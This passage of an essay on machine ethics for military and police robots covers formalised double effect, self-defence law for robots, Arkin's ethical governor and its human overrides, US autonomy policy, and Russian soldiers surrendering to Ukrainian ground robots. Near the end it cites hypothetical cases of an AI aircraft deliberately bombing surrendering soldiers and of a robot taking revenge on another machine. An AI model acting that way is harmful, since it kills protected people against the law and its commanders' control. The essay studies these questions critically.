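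Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that their formalisation already includes triple effect, which they describe as allowing harm as a means if the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. The obvious way to get this from their conditions, dropping the test for means and keeping the tests for intention, would permit pushing the man in front of the trolley, because the push failed only the test for means. Kamm's doctrine forbids the push, so the program would need to represent what an agent intends as a step toward its goal as well as the goal itself. RAIR Lab lists a 2018 paper called "Toward Automating the Doctrine of Triple Effect", so the laboratory evidently thought there was more to do.

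It isn't certain that the loop switch is permissible, so there may be nothing to explain. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that most people in one set of experiments judged it impermissible, although the philosopher Michael Otsuka writes that most moral philosophers judge it permissible. In *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008), Matthew Liao argues that Kamm's distinction, even if sound, doesn't seem to apply to the loop case, and he doubts that the distinction matters morally.

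### Self-sacrifice

A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades is a textbook example of what double effect permits, because he intends to block the blast and merely foresees his own death. The deletion test, however, classifies the act as impermissible. Deleting every premise that mentions him leaves nothing to block the blast, so his comrades die and the test counts his death as a means.

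The Rensselaer group found that the standard doctrine doesn't match what people do when they can sacrifice themselves, and extended its formalism to cover this. RAIR Lab lists the result as "A Formal Model of True Self-Sacrifice", by Govindarajulu, Bringsjord, Rikhiya Ghosh and Matthew Peveler. A simple repair would be to exempt harm to the agent itself from the rule against using harm as a means. An example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan supports treating this harm differently. If someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, everyone would say that the shover intended the harm to him as a means. The physical events are the same as when the soldier throws himself on it, so the difference seems to lie in who makes the sacrifice.

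On the trolley paper's scale, only the deaths of people have a negative value, so a robot that covers a grenade sacrifices nothing, and there is no bad effect to excuse under the doctrine. The same is true of a commander who orders the robot to do it, since in moral terms he is using up equipment.

### Does a robot have anything to defend?

American law is similar. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) explain in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* that a person who claims self-defence generally needs a reasonable belief that physical harm is imminent, and must respond in proportion to the threat. A robot is property and has no right to preserve itself, so a person who feels threatened by one may be justified in destroying it, even if the threat was fairly small. The three engineers recommend that robotics companies say publicly that a person's physical well-being always matters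 more than the robot's.

This makes it hard for a robot to know who the attacker is. In one example, a delivery robot follows a pedestrian home at night, keeping what its software treats as a polite distance, then speeds up to overtake. If the frightened pedestrian kicks it, the law may well regard him as acting in self-defence. In that case, a robot that hit back would be using force against someone who was within his rights.

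The requirement of imminence would also rule out what Robert did, because force used after the danger has passed is not self-defence and the sparkbot was already in custody. Judging when a danger has passed takes social knowledge. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which Rowe kicked another man and stepped back, and the man then came at him with a knife. The court held that stepping back had revived Rowe's right to defend himself, because people understand it as a sign of withdrawal. A robot would have to recognise that sign in others, and it would have no widely understood equivalent to use itself.

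A robot with no right to preserve itself can still have reasons to avoid being destroyed. A robot medic, for example, can't treat anyone after an enemy robot destroys it. If a soldier will die without the medic's help, disabling the enemy robot has a net benefit of 1 on the trolley paper's scale, and the act passes. Because that benefit is the soldier's life, the medic is defending the soldier rather than itself.

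Defence of a third person is the best argument for letting a robot use force. The law lets one person use force to protect another, mainly because the victim has a right not to be harmed. The victim has that right whether the rescuer is a neighbour or a machine, so the robot's lack of rights seems irrelevant. Still, in every established form of defence that Zhu and colleagues list, the protector is human. A court that asked whether a robot's belief was reasonable would have to decide whose belief to examine, and would probably choose that of the people who built or deployed the robot.

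Even if robots may defend others, they should probably meet a stricter standard than people do. People may give their own lives some priority, and those who use too much force in terror for their lives are partly excused. Neither reason applies to a machine that has no life to lose and feels no fear. The political philosopher Michael Walzer holds that those who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk to reduce it, and a robot can accept far more risk than a person can. It could stand between the fighter and the soldier and be stabbed instead. Ronald Arkin has argued similarly for armed robots, which can hold their fire because they need not protect themselves.

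The evidence on public acceptance of police robots is discouraging. In the research that Zhu and colleagues review, communities in several US cities reacted mostly negatively to them, and residents complained about the cost, the danger and the lack of consultation. Women were less receptive than men to police robots on patrol. Attitudes to robots in general improve with familiarity. The findings on police robots concern surveillance and patrols, though, and someone who objects to a robot patrolling the street might welcome one that stepped in front of an attacker.

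### Objections to the doctrine

The most practical objection is that people set the utilities by hand. In the medic example, the fighter's broken arm could count for up to 0.5 before the act failed the doctrine's test, and no measurement can establish whether the right figure is 0.2 or 0.6. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that learning a utility function may be very hard, and assume that the robot has one. They could reply that the doctrine needs only rough values, since most real cases won't be close to the threshold. That is reasonable for a trolley that kills one person instead of five, but less so for one attacker and one victim, where the result depends largely on the values assigned to the two people.

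Another objection is that a program's intentions depend on how somebody describes its goals. If the medic's duty is "keep the soldier alive", it doesn't intend to hurt the fighter, but if its duty is "incapacitate anyone who attacks the soldier", it does, and the act fails the doctrine's test even though the motors make the same movements. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord insist that intentions are real features of a system and can't be inferred from its utilities. For example, most people would value winning a million dollars highly but don't intend to win it, because they know they probably can't. The paper also imagines two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a dog or a person. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other acts permissibly.

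The best reply to the objection is that the two descriptions of the medic's duty predict different behaviour. If the fighter dropped his knife and ran, a medic that intended only to keep the soldier alive would let him go, while one that intended to incapacitate attackers would chase him. The difference is therefore testable, provided the formula controls the robot. The paper concedes that verification is impossible for a system whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Asking such a system what it intends would mean relying on its honesty.

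Some philosophers reject the doctrine. Joshua Knobe, a consultant on the Navy's project, showed that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose a man diverts a trolley to spare a rare wildflower and kills a workman on the other track. Many would say he intended the death, though they wouldn't say so of someone who diverted the trolley to save five people. If moral judgements shape descriptions of intention, intention can't be a neutral basis for those judgements, and a programmer who lists a robot's intentions may already be judging its actions. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose papers made the trolley problem famous, later decided that a bystander should not switch the trolley at all, so even the program's "correct" answer is in dispute.

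Govindarajulu and Bringsjord can answer that they don't need the doctrine to be true, because they want robots to settle dilemmas as people would, and a large experiment found that people's choices in trolley problems fit the doctrine whatever their background. But in self-defence, the doctrine may not explain even why a human would be permitted to kill. Someone who kills an attacker with overwhelming force seems to use the attacker's death as a means of surviving, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if such killings are permissible, it must be for some reason other than double effect.

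## A software governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted armed robots designed to put civilians' lives above their own survival, so that no one would have to justify a robot's actions as self-defence. In 2006 he proposed a three-part project to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years. The Navy's later project at Tufts and Rensselaer received 25 times as much. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the Army grant was far smaller than any of his earlier defence grants, and that he had been surprised when people at an Army meeting didn't laugh at him for raising robot ethics.

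The work began with an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, robotics researchers and the general public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 56% of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59% thought a robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man who liked technology and robots, and only 11% were women. A more representative sample might well have been more hostile, since the general public was less accepting of military robots than the other groups.

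### From a proposed attack to a permitted one

In Arkin's design, the robot's ordinary software consists of behaviours that react to the sensors and propose a response, such as flying on or releasing a weapon. Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, interviewed Arkin about the four components he added:

- *Ethical behavioural control* puts limits inside each behaviour, so that it tends to propose a lawful response in the first place.
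- The *ethical governor* checks every lethal proposal just before it reaches the weapons.
- The *ethical adaptor* takes weapons away from the robot after an attack does more harm than predicted.
- The *responsibility adviser* tells operators what they are answerable for and handles their overrides.

The governor is named after the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* defines the governor's job in terms of sets. P is the set of all responses the robot could make, and ρ is the response it is about to make. The lethal responses in P divide into an ethical set, P<sub>l-ethical</sub>, and an unethical set, P<sub>l-unethical</sub>. The robot may carry out ρ if it is nonlethal or belongs to P<sub>l-ethical</sub>. If ρ belongs to P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, the governor replaces it with the null response, ø,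 or with an acceptable alternative.

Because the governor examines only lethal responses, it would not stop a robot guard from breaking a prisoner's arm.

Constraints determine which lethal responses are ethical. A prohibition, F, comes from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement, which are the military's instructions on when its forces may fire. An obligation, O, comes only from the rules of engagement. With *n* prohibitions and *m* obligations in force, the robot may use lethal force only if this formula is true:

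(¬F₁ ∧ ¬F₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ)

In words, no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. SDL permits whatever it doesn't forbid, but the governor permits killing only when it is obligatory. Its rules also can't produce moral dilemmas, because prohibitions always override obligations and the robot can always comply by holding its fire. The drawback is that the robot would hold its fire even while enemy soldiers in a cemetery shelled a village. The law of war is more flexible, because a protected site can lose its protection if fighters attack from it.

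How well requiring an obligation protects people depends on how well commanders write the rules of engagement. One obligation in the prototype simply required the robot to engage enemy convoys.

The governor applies these constraints only after the robot has identified its target. The perception system assigns each target a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty, λ. If λ is below the mission's threshold, τ, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better view. The laws of war are stored in a long-term memory that nobody can change without special permission from two people, while the rules of engagement are stored in a short-term memory and change with each mission. The prototype expressed all of them in propositional logic. Arkin and colleagues thought the laws of war were explicit enough not to need deontic logic, which they considered better suited to subjects like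 health care.

### A funeral in the kill zone

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions. A simulated unmanned aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs along a set route over two "kill zones", the areas where it had authority to attack. To give the governor attacks to evaluate, the team had the aircraft's behaviours propose one on every enemy target it identified.

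In the first zone, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, a scene the team based loosely on a real event. The behaviours propose an attack. The governor turns the sensor and map data into statements that the target is identified, is a group of soldiers, is inside the kill zone, and is close to a cultural landmark. It then checks the prohibitions.

| Prohibition | Origin | Does it apply? |
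|---|---|---|
| No attacks outside the mission's boundaries | Rules of engagement | No. The soldiers are inside the kill zone. |
| No attacks on cultural property | Laws of war | Yes. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. |
| No attacks on civilian hospitals | Laws of war | No. The only hospital is in the other zone. |

One prohibition is enough. The governor blocks the attack, the aircraft resumes its mission, and the human commander gets a message with the reason.

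The team's coded prohibition differs from the law it came from. The law forbids attacks on cultural property, and the description stored with the constraint mentions religious buildings, art, science and historic monuments. The formula, `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`, forbids attacking anyone near such a place. Programmers chose to cover the surrounding area and to count a cemetery as a cultural landmark. Both decisions favour restraint, but the governor would have applied a less cautious translation in the same way.

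The constraint also protects the cemetery rather than the mourners. The governor assesses each action the behaviours propose afresh, using new evidence, so the prohibition no longer applies once the soldiers leave the cemetery and walk down a road inside the kill zone. If the rules of engagement oblige the aircraft to attack groups of soldiers, only the proportionality calculation then protects any relatives walking beside them.

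### A convoy and a taxi

For that calculation, a person first rates the target's military necessity from 1 to 5. A table then gives the most collateral damage the attack is allowed to cause: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5.

The program starts with the most effective weapon on board and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that violate a prohibition, then picks the remaining one with the lowest estimate of casualties and damage to buildings. If that estimate is above the allowance, the program tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot doesn't fire.

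In the second kill zone, the aircraft encounters an enemy convoy with a necessity of 2. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack itself, and the obligation to engage convoys applies. Releasing the guided bomb from some positions would damage the hospital, so the program rejects those positions. It finds another that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

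The team based this step on Walzer's stricter version of double effect, which requires attackers to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible. The program doesn't meet that requirement, because it stops at the first weapon whose harm is within the allowance and never checks whether a missile would have spared the taxi.

In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb is 90% effective against a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile is 20% effective and endangers them within 20 feet. If those percentages are independent chances of success, firing all four missiles would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). The program never compares that option with the bomb, though many commanders would accept the lower odds against an unimportant convoy to save the people in the taxi.

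### Guilt as a number

Predictions of damage are sometimes wrong, and the adaptor is meant to limit the consequences. It keeps a running total that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they are clear that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the robot compares the harm it can observe with the harm it predicted. If the actual harm is greater by more than a set margin, the total rises by:

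guilt = *a* × (β − θ)

Here β is a weighted sum of the damage, plus an amount for any criticism from the operator, and θ is a threshold fixed for each robot before the mission. The factor *a* is 1 when military necessity is low, 0.75 when it is medium and 0.5 when it is high. The total can't fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes. Each class of weapon shuts down at its own cut-off, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. When the total reaches the maximum, all weapons shut down until people have reviewed what happened, but the robot can still do reconnaissance.

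In the team's demonstration, an unmanned helicopter on a medium-necessity mission bombs an enemy unit and expects no harm to civilians. The blast kills two civilians and badly damages a building. Each civilian death has a weight of 1. Civilian deaths beyond what the target justified have a weight of 50 for each step by which the robot underestimated them, and excess damage to buildings has a weight of 25. The calculation leaves out θ:

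0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

This is above the cut-off for bombs, so the helicopter has to use missiles on its next target. That attack also kills more civilians than predicted, which raises the total to its maximum of 100, and the helicopter loses all its weapons.

All the weights are placeholders, but the adaptor has a problem that doesn't depend on them. When the robot assesses itself, it adds guilt for civilian deaths only if it didn't predict them. If it predicts that an attack will kill ten civilians and ten die, it adds no guilt, however often this happens. If it predicts no deaths and causes one, it adds 0.75 × (1 + 50), or 38.25. The factor *a* also lets the robot make more mistakes on missions that matter more, which is questionable. The bombing that added 57.75 to the helicopter's guilt would have added 38.5 on a high-necessity mission. Arkin and colleagues think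 that even a crude mechanism for laying down arms is better than none, which is reasonable because the adaptor can only take weapons away.

### Overruling the robot

The governor blocks any attack unless somebody has already accepted responsibility for it. According to Communications of the ACM, the responsibility adviser also gives operators two overrides. One stops the robot from shooting. The other lets an operator go ahead with an attack that the governor has blocked. The adviser first displays the reason for the block, two people must then approve the use of the weapon, and a message goes to military lawyers for later review. Arkin hoped that this would discourage soldiers from ordering illegal attacks.

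With the override, the formal guarantee is only that the robot never carries out an unethical lethal response unless two people tell it to. Arkin could hardly have left the override out, given how crude some of the constraints are. A commander whose village is under fire from a cemetery needs a way around the cultural-property rule. But authorization from two people would also allow the robot to bomb the funeral, and the only safeguard left would then be the prospect of punishment, which depends on how the law assigns responsibility for war crimes.

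### Could a robot behave better than a soldier?

The project's hypothesis, which Arkin defended in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, is that intelligent robots can behave more ethically in battle than humans currently can. He didn't expect them to be perfect. Soldiers sometimes kill out of anger or a desire for revenge, but robots can be built without those feelings. Robots can also carry more kinds of sensors than a person has and combine data from more vantage points than a person could follow.

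His most interesting argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may die if he waits to find out, so he may shoot too soon. A robot can wait, move closer, or let the man fire first. Its governor can therefore use a very high τ, which means the robot can kill fewer civilians by mistake.

The argument is sound, but it covers only cases in which the robot alone is in danger. If the man is approaching a group of soldiers or a family, waiting puts their lives at risk, and the robot is in much the same position as the soldier. Arkin held that an ethical robot must sacrifice itself for civilians, but he admitted that nobody can guarantee that armies will build robots that do. An army that has paid millions for a robot may prefer it to shoot rather than risk being destroyed.

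Noel Sharkey doubted that a robot could meet even the governor's first condition, identifying the target correctly. The laws of war define a civilian as somebody who isn't a combatant, which gives a programmer no definite feature for the robot to detect, especially where fighters wear no uniform. Arkin and colleagues conceded that accurate identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations, and simply assumed that it would become possible.

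Object recognition has improved enormously since then, but critics say the difficulty lies in interpreting what a person is doing. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which, but in his view a machine only compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos once led a platoon of US Army Rangers, and his title refers to a day in Afghanistan in 2009 when information from radio intercepts, snipers and machine gunners all indicated the same enemy location. He authorised his men to fire, but the information was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded.

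Ramos's own case is awkward for him because human judgement failed in it, and he grants that software might have caught the contradictions in his information. The case supports using machines to advise the person who decides. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause mistakes. Arkin, too, wanted to confine his system to narrow tasks, and to wars between states rather than counter-insurgency. But the tasks he suggested to Weng included clearing buildings, the kind of close combat where Ramos thinks machines are weakest.

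An attack in Ukraine shows that recognising an object is not enough to judge a target. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with software that appeared to have picked out the exact target, probably the propane tanks. Human operators share the blame for the deaths because they had directed the drone to the petrol station, but recognising a propane tank does not establish whether civilians are standing beside it.

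Sharkey's other objection concerns proportionality. He distinguished the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim that do the least collateral damage from the hard problem of deciding whether the military advantage is worth any civilian lives at all. He thought only a human commander could judge the hard problem, because military advantage and civilian lives can't be measured on a common scale. Arkin's program handles the easy problem by searching through weapons and release positions, though imperfectly, as the taxi shows. It settles the hard one with a table that somebody filled in beforehand and a number from 1 to 5 that somebody assigned to the convoy.

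Sharkey is right that the program doesn't judge proportionality, but this is a weaker objection to Arkin than it seems, because people still make the judgement earlier, in general terms. They lose the chance to reconsider when those terms fit a case badly, for example when the "low" collateral damage turns out to be a family in a taxi.

Whether robots would behave better than soldiers depends on error rates, which the simulations can't measure. They gave the governor correct identifications, so they tested the rules but not the robot's ability to apply them to real people. The governor does not address another worry from the survey, in which 69% of respondents thought robots would make wars easier to start.

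### From the battlefield to the clinic

Arkin never intended the system for use in the field, and the project ended around 2010. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers on defence contracts hand in their work and get little or no feedback.

He then adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease, in a project with Tufts University funded by the National Science Foundation. Early in the disease, some patients lose movement in their facial muscles, so their caregivers can no longer read their expressions and the relationship may deteriorate. In the new version, guides to occupational therapy replaced the laws of war. If the patient or caregiver starts yelling or walks out of the room, the robot steps in firmly. Besides guilt, the adaptor now tracks the patient's shame and embarrassment and the caregiver's empathy, and it prompts subtler gestures from the robot before either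 person yells or leaves.

Doing nothing was always a safe default for the military governor, but it isn't for a robot watching a caregiver shout at a patient. Arkin's group therefore replaced the governor's constraints with rules that can start an action as well as block one. When Weng interviewed Arkin in February 2017, the group was testing the rules on people aged 50 or over and had not yet tried them with patients.

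### US policy in late 2026

American policy doesn't require a weapon to have anything like Arkin's governor. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

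Most of the requirements in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons concern people and procedures. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that those who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is in an exempt category, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023). Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who explained the 2023 revision to Breaking Defense, said that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system. A governor might help a weapon pass the reviews, but a weapon could also pass without one.

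On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new version should also cover the software that selects targets and commands whole groups of drones. This would matter for a system like Arkin's, which restricts the weapons of a single robot and would have no control over a targeting program elsewhere on the network. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public statement of the rules.

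Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on September 30, 2026 (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

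The department also has six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. They include real-time monitoring, but they are guidance and not binding. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that teaches the tenets to the rest of the department had permission to hire ten people but had only three in February.

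## Soldiers who surrender to unmanned machines

Arkin's governor controls whether a robot may attack. Once a soldier surrenders, his opponents must stop attacking him and take charge of him. Since 2025, several Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered with only machines in sight, and their cases show what information a robot would need to detain someone.

### The captures

On July 9, 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region without using infantry in the assault. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* gives the brigade's account. A unit called NC13 attacked with explosive aerial drones and with ground robots carrying anti-tank mines. As one robot approached a wrecked dugout, the Russians there wrote on cardboard that they wanted to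 surrender, and the Ukrainians saw the message through a drone's camera. Aerial drones then guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them into custody. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports that a pilot controlled the machines from miles behind the front.

Other accounts of that summer don't quite match. NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told CNN that the position fell without a single shot, which is true only if drone strikes don't count as shots. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes seventeen prisoners and a robot that fired a rocket and broadcast the message "Surrender or die". The columnist may have meant a different operation or confused the details of this one.

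DevDroid, a Ukrainian robot maker, released a video of another capture on January 27, 2026. SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026) reports that three Russians in white winter camouflage came out of a badly damaged building with their hands raised. One at a time, they approached a robot armed with a machine gun, took off their gear and lay down beside it. Jauns.lv's *Krievu okupanti padodas ukraiņu sauszemes robotam* (2026) adds that drones had been attacking them and that one of the men was wounded. The operators of the robot and an aerial drone watched them until they reached Ukrainian positions, where soldiers took them prisoner.

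Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) calls this robot autonomous. But Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* describes it as remotely operated, with some artificial intelligence for detecting and tracking targets, and quotes its manufacturer, DevDroid, saying that the mission "was completed remotely". DevDroid has little reason to understate what its product can do, so Litnarovych's description is probably right.

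Earlier that month, a special unit of Ukraine's security service used a larger DevDroid robot to carry a Russian prisoner away from the front, then handed him over to colleagues (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026)). Ukrainian forces had already captured him, so he didn't surrender to the robot, but moving a prisoner away from the front is part of a captor's job.

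The largest group of prisoners came from Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the east in September 2026. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that Ukraine dropped armed robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled them from distant command centres. The Ukrainian army says it captured more than 250 men, a figure CNN could not verify. In the army's video, Ukrainian soldiers guard the prisoners closely as they walk through a forest in single file. In NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), Ukrainian staff officer Petro Horbatenko said the Russians surrendered because they were surrounded and starving, and that whole units gave up together with their officers.

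In these captures, people recognised the surrenders, held their fire and arranged custody, often from far away. No report describes a machine that reasoned about its duties. Zinkevych wants people to keep doing this work because he doubts that artificial intelligence can reliably tell friend from foe.

The reports also come almost entirely from the captors and the manufacturer, who benefit from publicising successes. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* mentions another Ukrainian assault, after which soldiers securing the position found Russian corpses. Nothing suggests that any of the dead had tried to surrender, but the position would have looked the same if an operator had missed an attempt. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that the robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026. With that many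 missions, a few videos can't show how often operators miss a surrender.

### What captors must and may do

The main rule is in Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine. A person is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too badly wounded or sick to defend himself. Nobody may attack him unless he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

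The ban covers anyone whom the attacker recognises as *hors de combat* and anyone who "should be recognized" as such. A robot using DCEC could have a rule that it must not fire if it believes a man is surrendering, but this would implement only half of the ban. If a dirty camera kept the robot from forming that belief, it could shoot men with their hands up without breaking its rule, even if the attacker should have recognised that they were surrendering.

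The law also forbids ordering or threatening that there will be no survivors. "Surrender or die" is not such a threat, because it offers the enemy a way to live. But surrendering won't protect them if the machine's operators can't see it and stop the attack in time.

Once soldiers are in the enemy's power, the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 requires their captors to treat them humanely, care for the wounded and move all prisoners away from the fighting. The table states the main rules in the terms of deontic logic and lists the facts a robot would have to detect to apply them.

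| Act | Status | What the robot would have to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking someone who is surrendering or too badly hurt to fight | Forbidden | What his gestures or messages mean, and whether he is conscious |
| Attacking an enemy who pretends to surrender and then opens fire | Permitted | Whether he is really attacking, and whether the men beside him are |
| Disarming a prisoner | Permitted | Which items are weapons and which he may keep, such as his helmet |
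| Shooting at an escaping prisoner | Permitted only as an extreme measure, after a warning | Whether he is escaping or running for cover, and whether he understood the warning |
| Treating the wounded | Obligatory | Who is hurt, how badly, and what help is available |
| Providing food and water | Obligatory | What the prisoners need and when they last ate and drank |
| Moving prisoners out of danger | Obligatory, unless a wounded man would be safer staying for the time being | The dangers where they are and along the route, and who is fit to travel |
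| Releasing prisoners when combat makes evacuation impossible | Obligatory, with feasible precautions for their safety | Whether captors can reach them, and where they could safely go |

These rules are easier to formalise than many moral codes because the law settles some of the conflicts between them. Moving a wounded prisoner may harm him, and leaving him near the fighting may kill him, so the Convention requires captors to compare the two risks. In January 2026, somebody had to decide whether the wounded Russian could make the journey to Ukrainian lines. A logic could state the Convention's rule in one line, and a simulation like the one the Bristol robots used could estimate the risks if it had the facts.

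Horbatenko told NV that Russian forces try to kill their own men when they see them surrendering, so a safe route has to avoid fire from both sides. Carrying a prisoner on a robot may be quicker than making him walk, but a robot with a heavy machine gun is a lawful target, which puts the prisoner riding on it at risk.

### Recognising surrender

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that recognising surrender would be much harder for machines than recognising soldiers. He suggests that a weapon might identify a soldier by finding a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. But a man who has laid his rifle at his feet and raised his hands still fits that description, so the weapon must also detect what he is doing.

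Signals of surrender also vary between countries and types of unit, so recognising one means recognising the soldier's intentions. Sparrow identifies three: to stop fighting and put himself under enemy control, to tell the enemy so, and to make this so clear that it would be unreasonable to miss it. The cardboard message of July 2025 expressed all three, but a machine that looked only for raised hands would have missed it. Soldiers also lie down to shoot, so a detector that reported only a man on the ground would not have shown whether the men who lay down beside the robot in January were surrendering.

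Today's vision-language models could probably read a cardboard sign in good light and follow a sequence of gestures. This weakens his argument about perception, at least when smoke or darkness doesn't hide the signal. These abilities help much less in detecting feigned surrender, because a deceiver tries to make it look exactly like a real one.

A weapon that always held its fire when it detected raised hands would be easy to fool, since soldiers could put their hands up whenever it arrived and go back to fighting when it left. Such deception is perfidy, which the law forbids. But a weapon that sometimes fired anyway would kill people who were surrendering honestly.

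Sparrow points out that soldiers might surrender in good faith to a weapon that can't take prisoners, wait for captors who never come, and be within their rights to rejoin the war after a reasonable time. The other side might then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he thinks would be disastrous. The Ukrainians avoided this problem by having soldiers ready to receive the prisoners.

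Sparrow considers three standards for how reliably a machine would have to recognise surrender: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. He doesn't choose between them, but the phrase "should be recognized" in Article 41 suggests at least the second. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies to critics who think autonomous weapons can't recognise surrender, and concludes that these weapons are a step toward less brutal warfare. That conclusion, like Arkin's similar claim, depends on error rates.

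Sparrow also looks for ways around the problem:

- **Ask a person before every attack.** This is close to what the Ukrainians do. Asking only in doubtful cases would not be enough, because a machine that mistakes a surrendering man for a fighter may have no doubts. The method also fails if the enemy jams the radio link or the fighting moves too fast.
- **Limit the targets or the weapons.** A robot could attack only other machines, or only people who are firing, but it would lose much of its military value. "Non-lethal" weapons still sometimes kill.
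- **Give soldiers surrender beacons.** Armies could agree on a radio signal, but few insurgents would carry the transmitters, and a soldier who lost his would have no way to surrender.
- **Use the weapons only where surrender is easy to see.** Tank crews turn the turret backward, open the hatches and climb out. Submarines surface. Sparrow thinks this is the most promising option.

Infantry in towns and jungle are the hardest case on his account, and the ruined building of January 2026 is close to it.

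How long a weapon runs on its own also matters. A torpedo can travel for up to forty minutes, and if the target ship surrenders in that time, Sparrow regards its sinking as a tragedy but not a war crime. But the commander of a weapon that hunts over a wide area for a long time has no idea who will have surrendered by the time it attacks, and Sparrow thinks using such a weapon may come close to refusing to let the enemy surrender. If the mine-carrying robots of July 2025 had run to the dugout without an operator, they could have killed the two survivors, because the cardboard message came after the attack had begun.

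### Who answers for the dead

In an earlier paper, *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of surrendering soldiers deliberately, not because of a malfunction. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may be taking revenge for destroyed robots, much as Robert did on the sparkbot. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds nobody who could fairly be charged for what the machine did.

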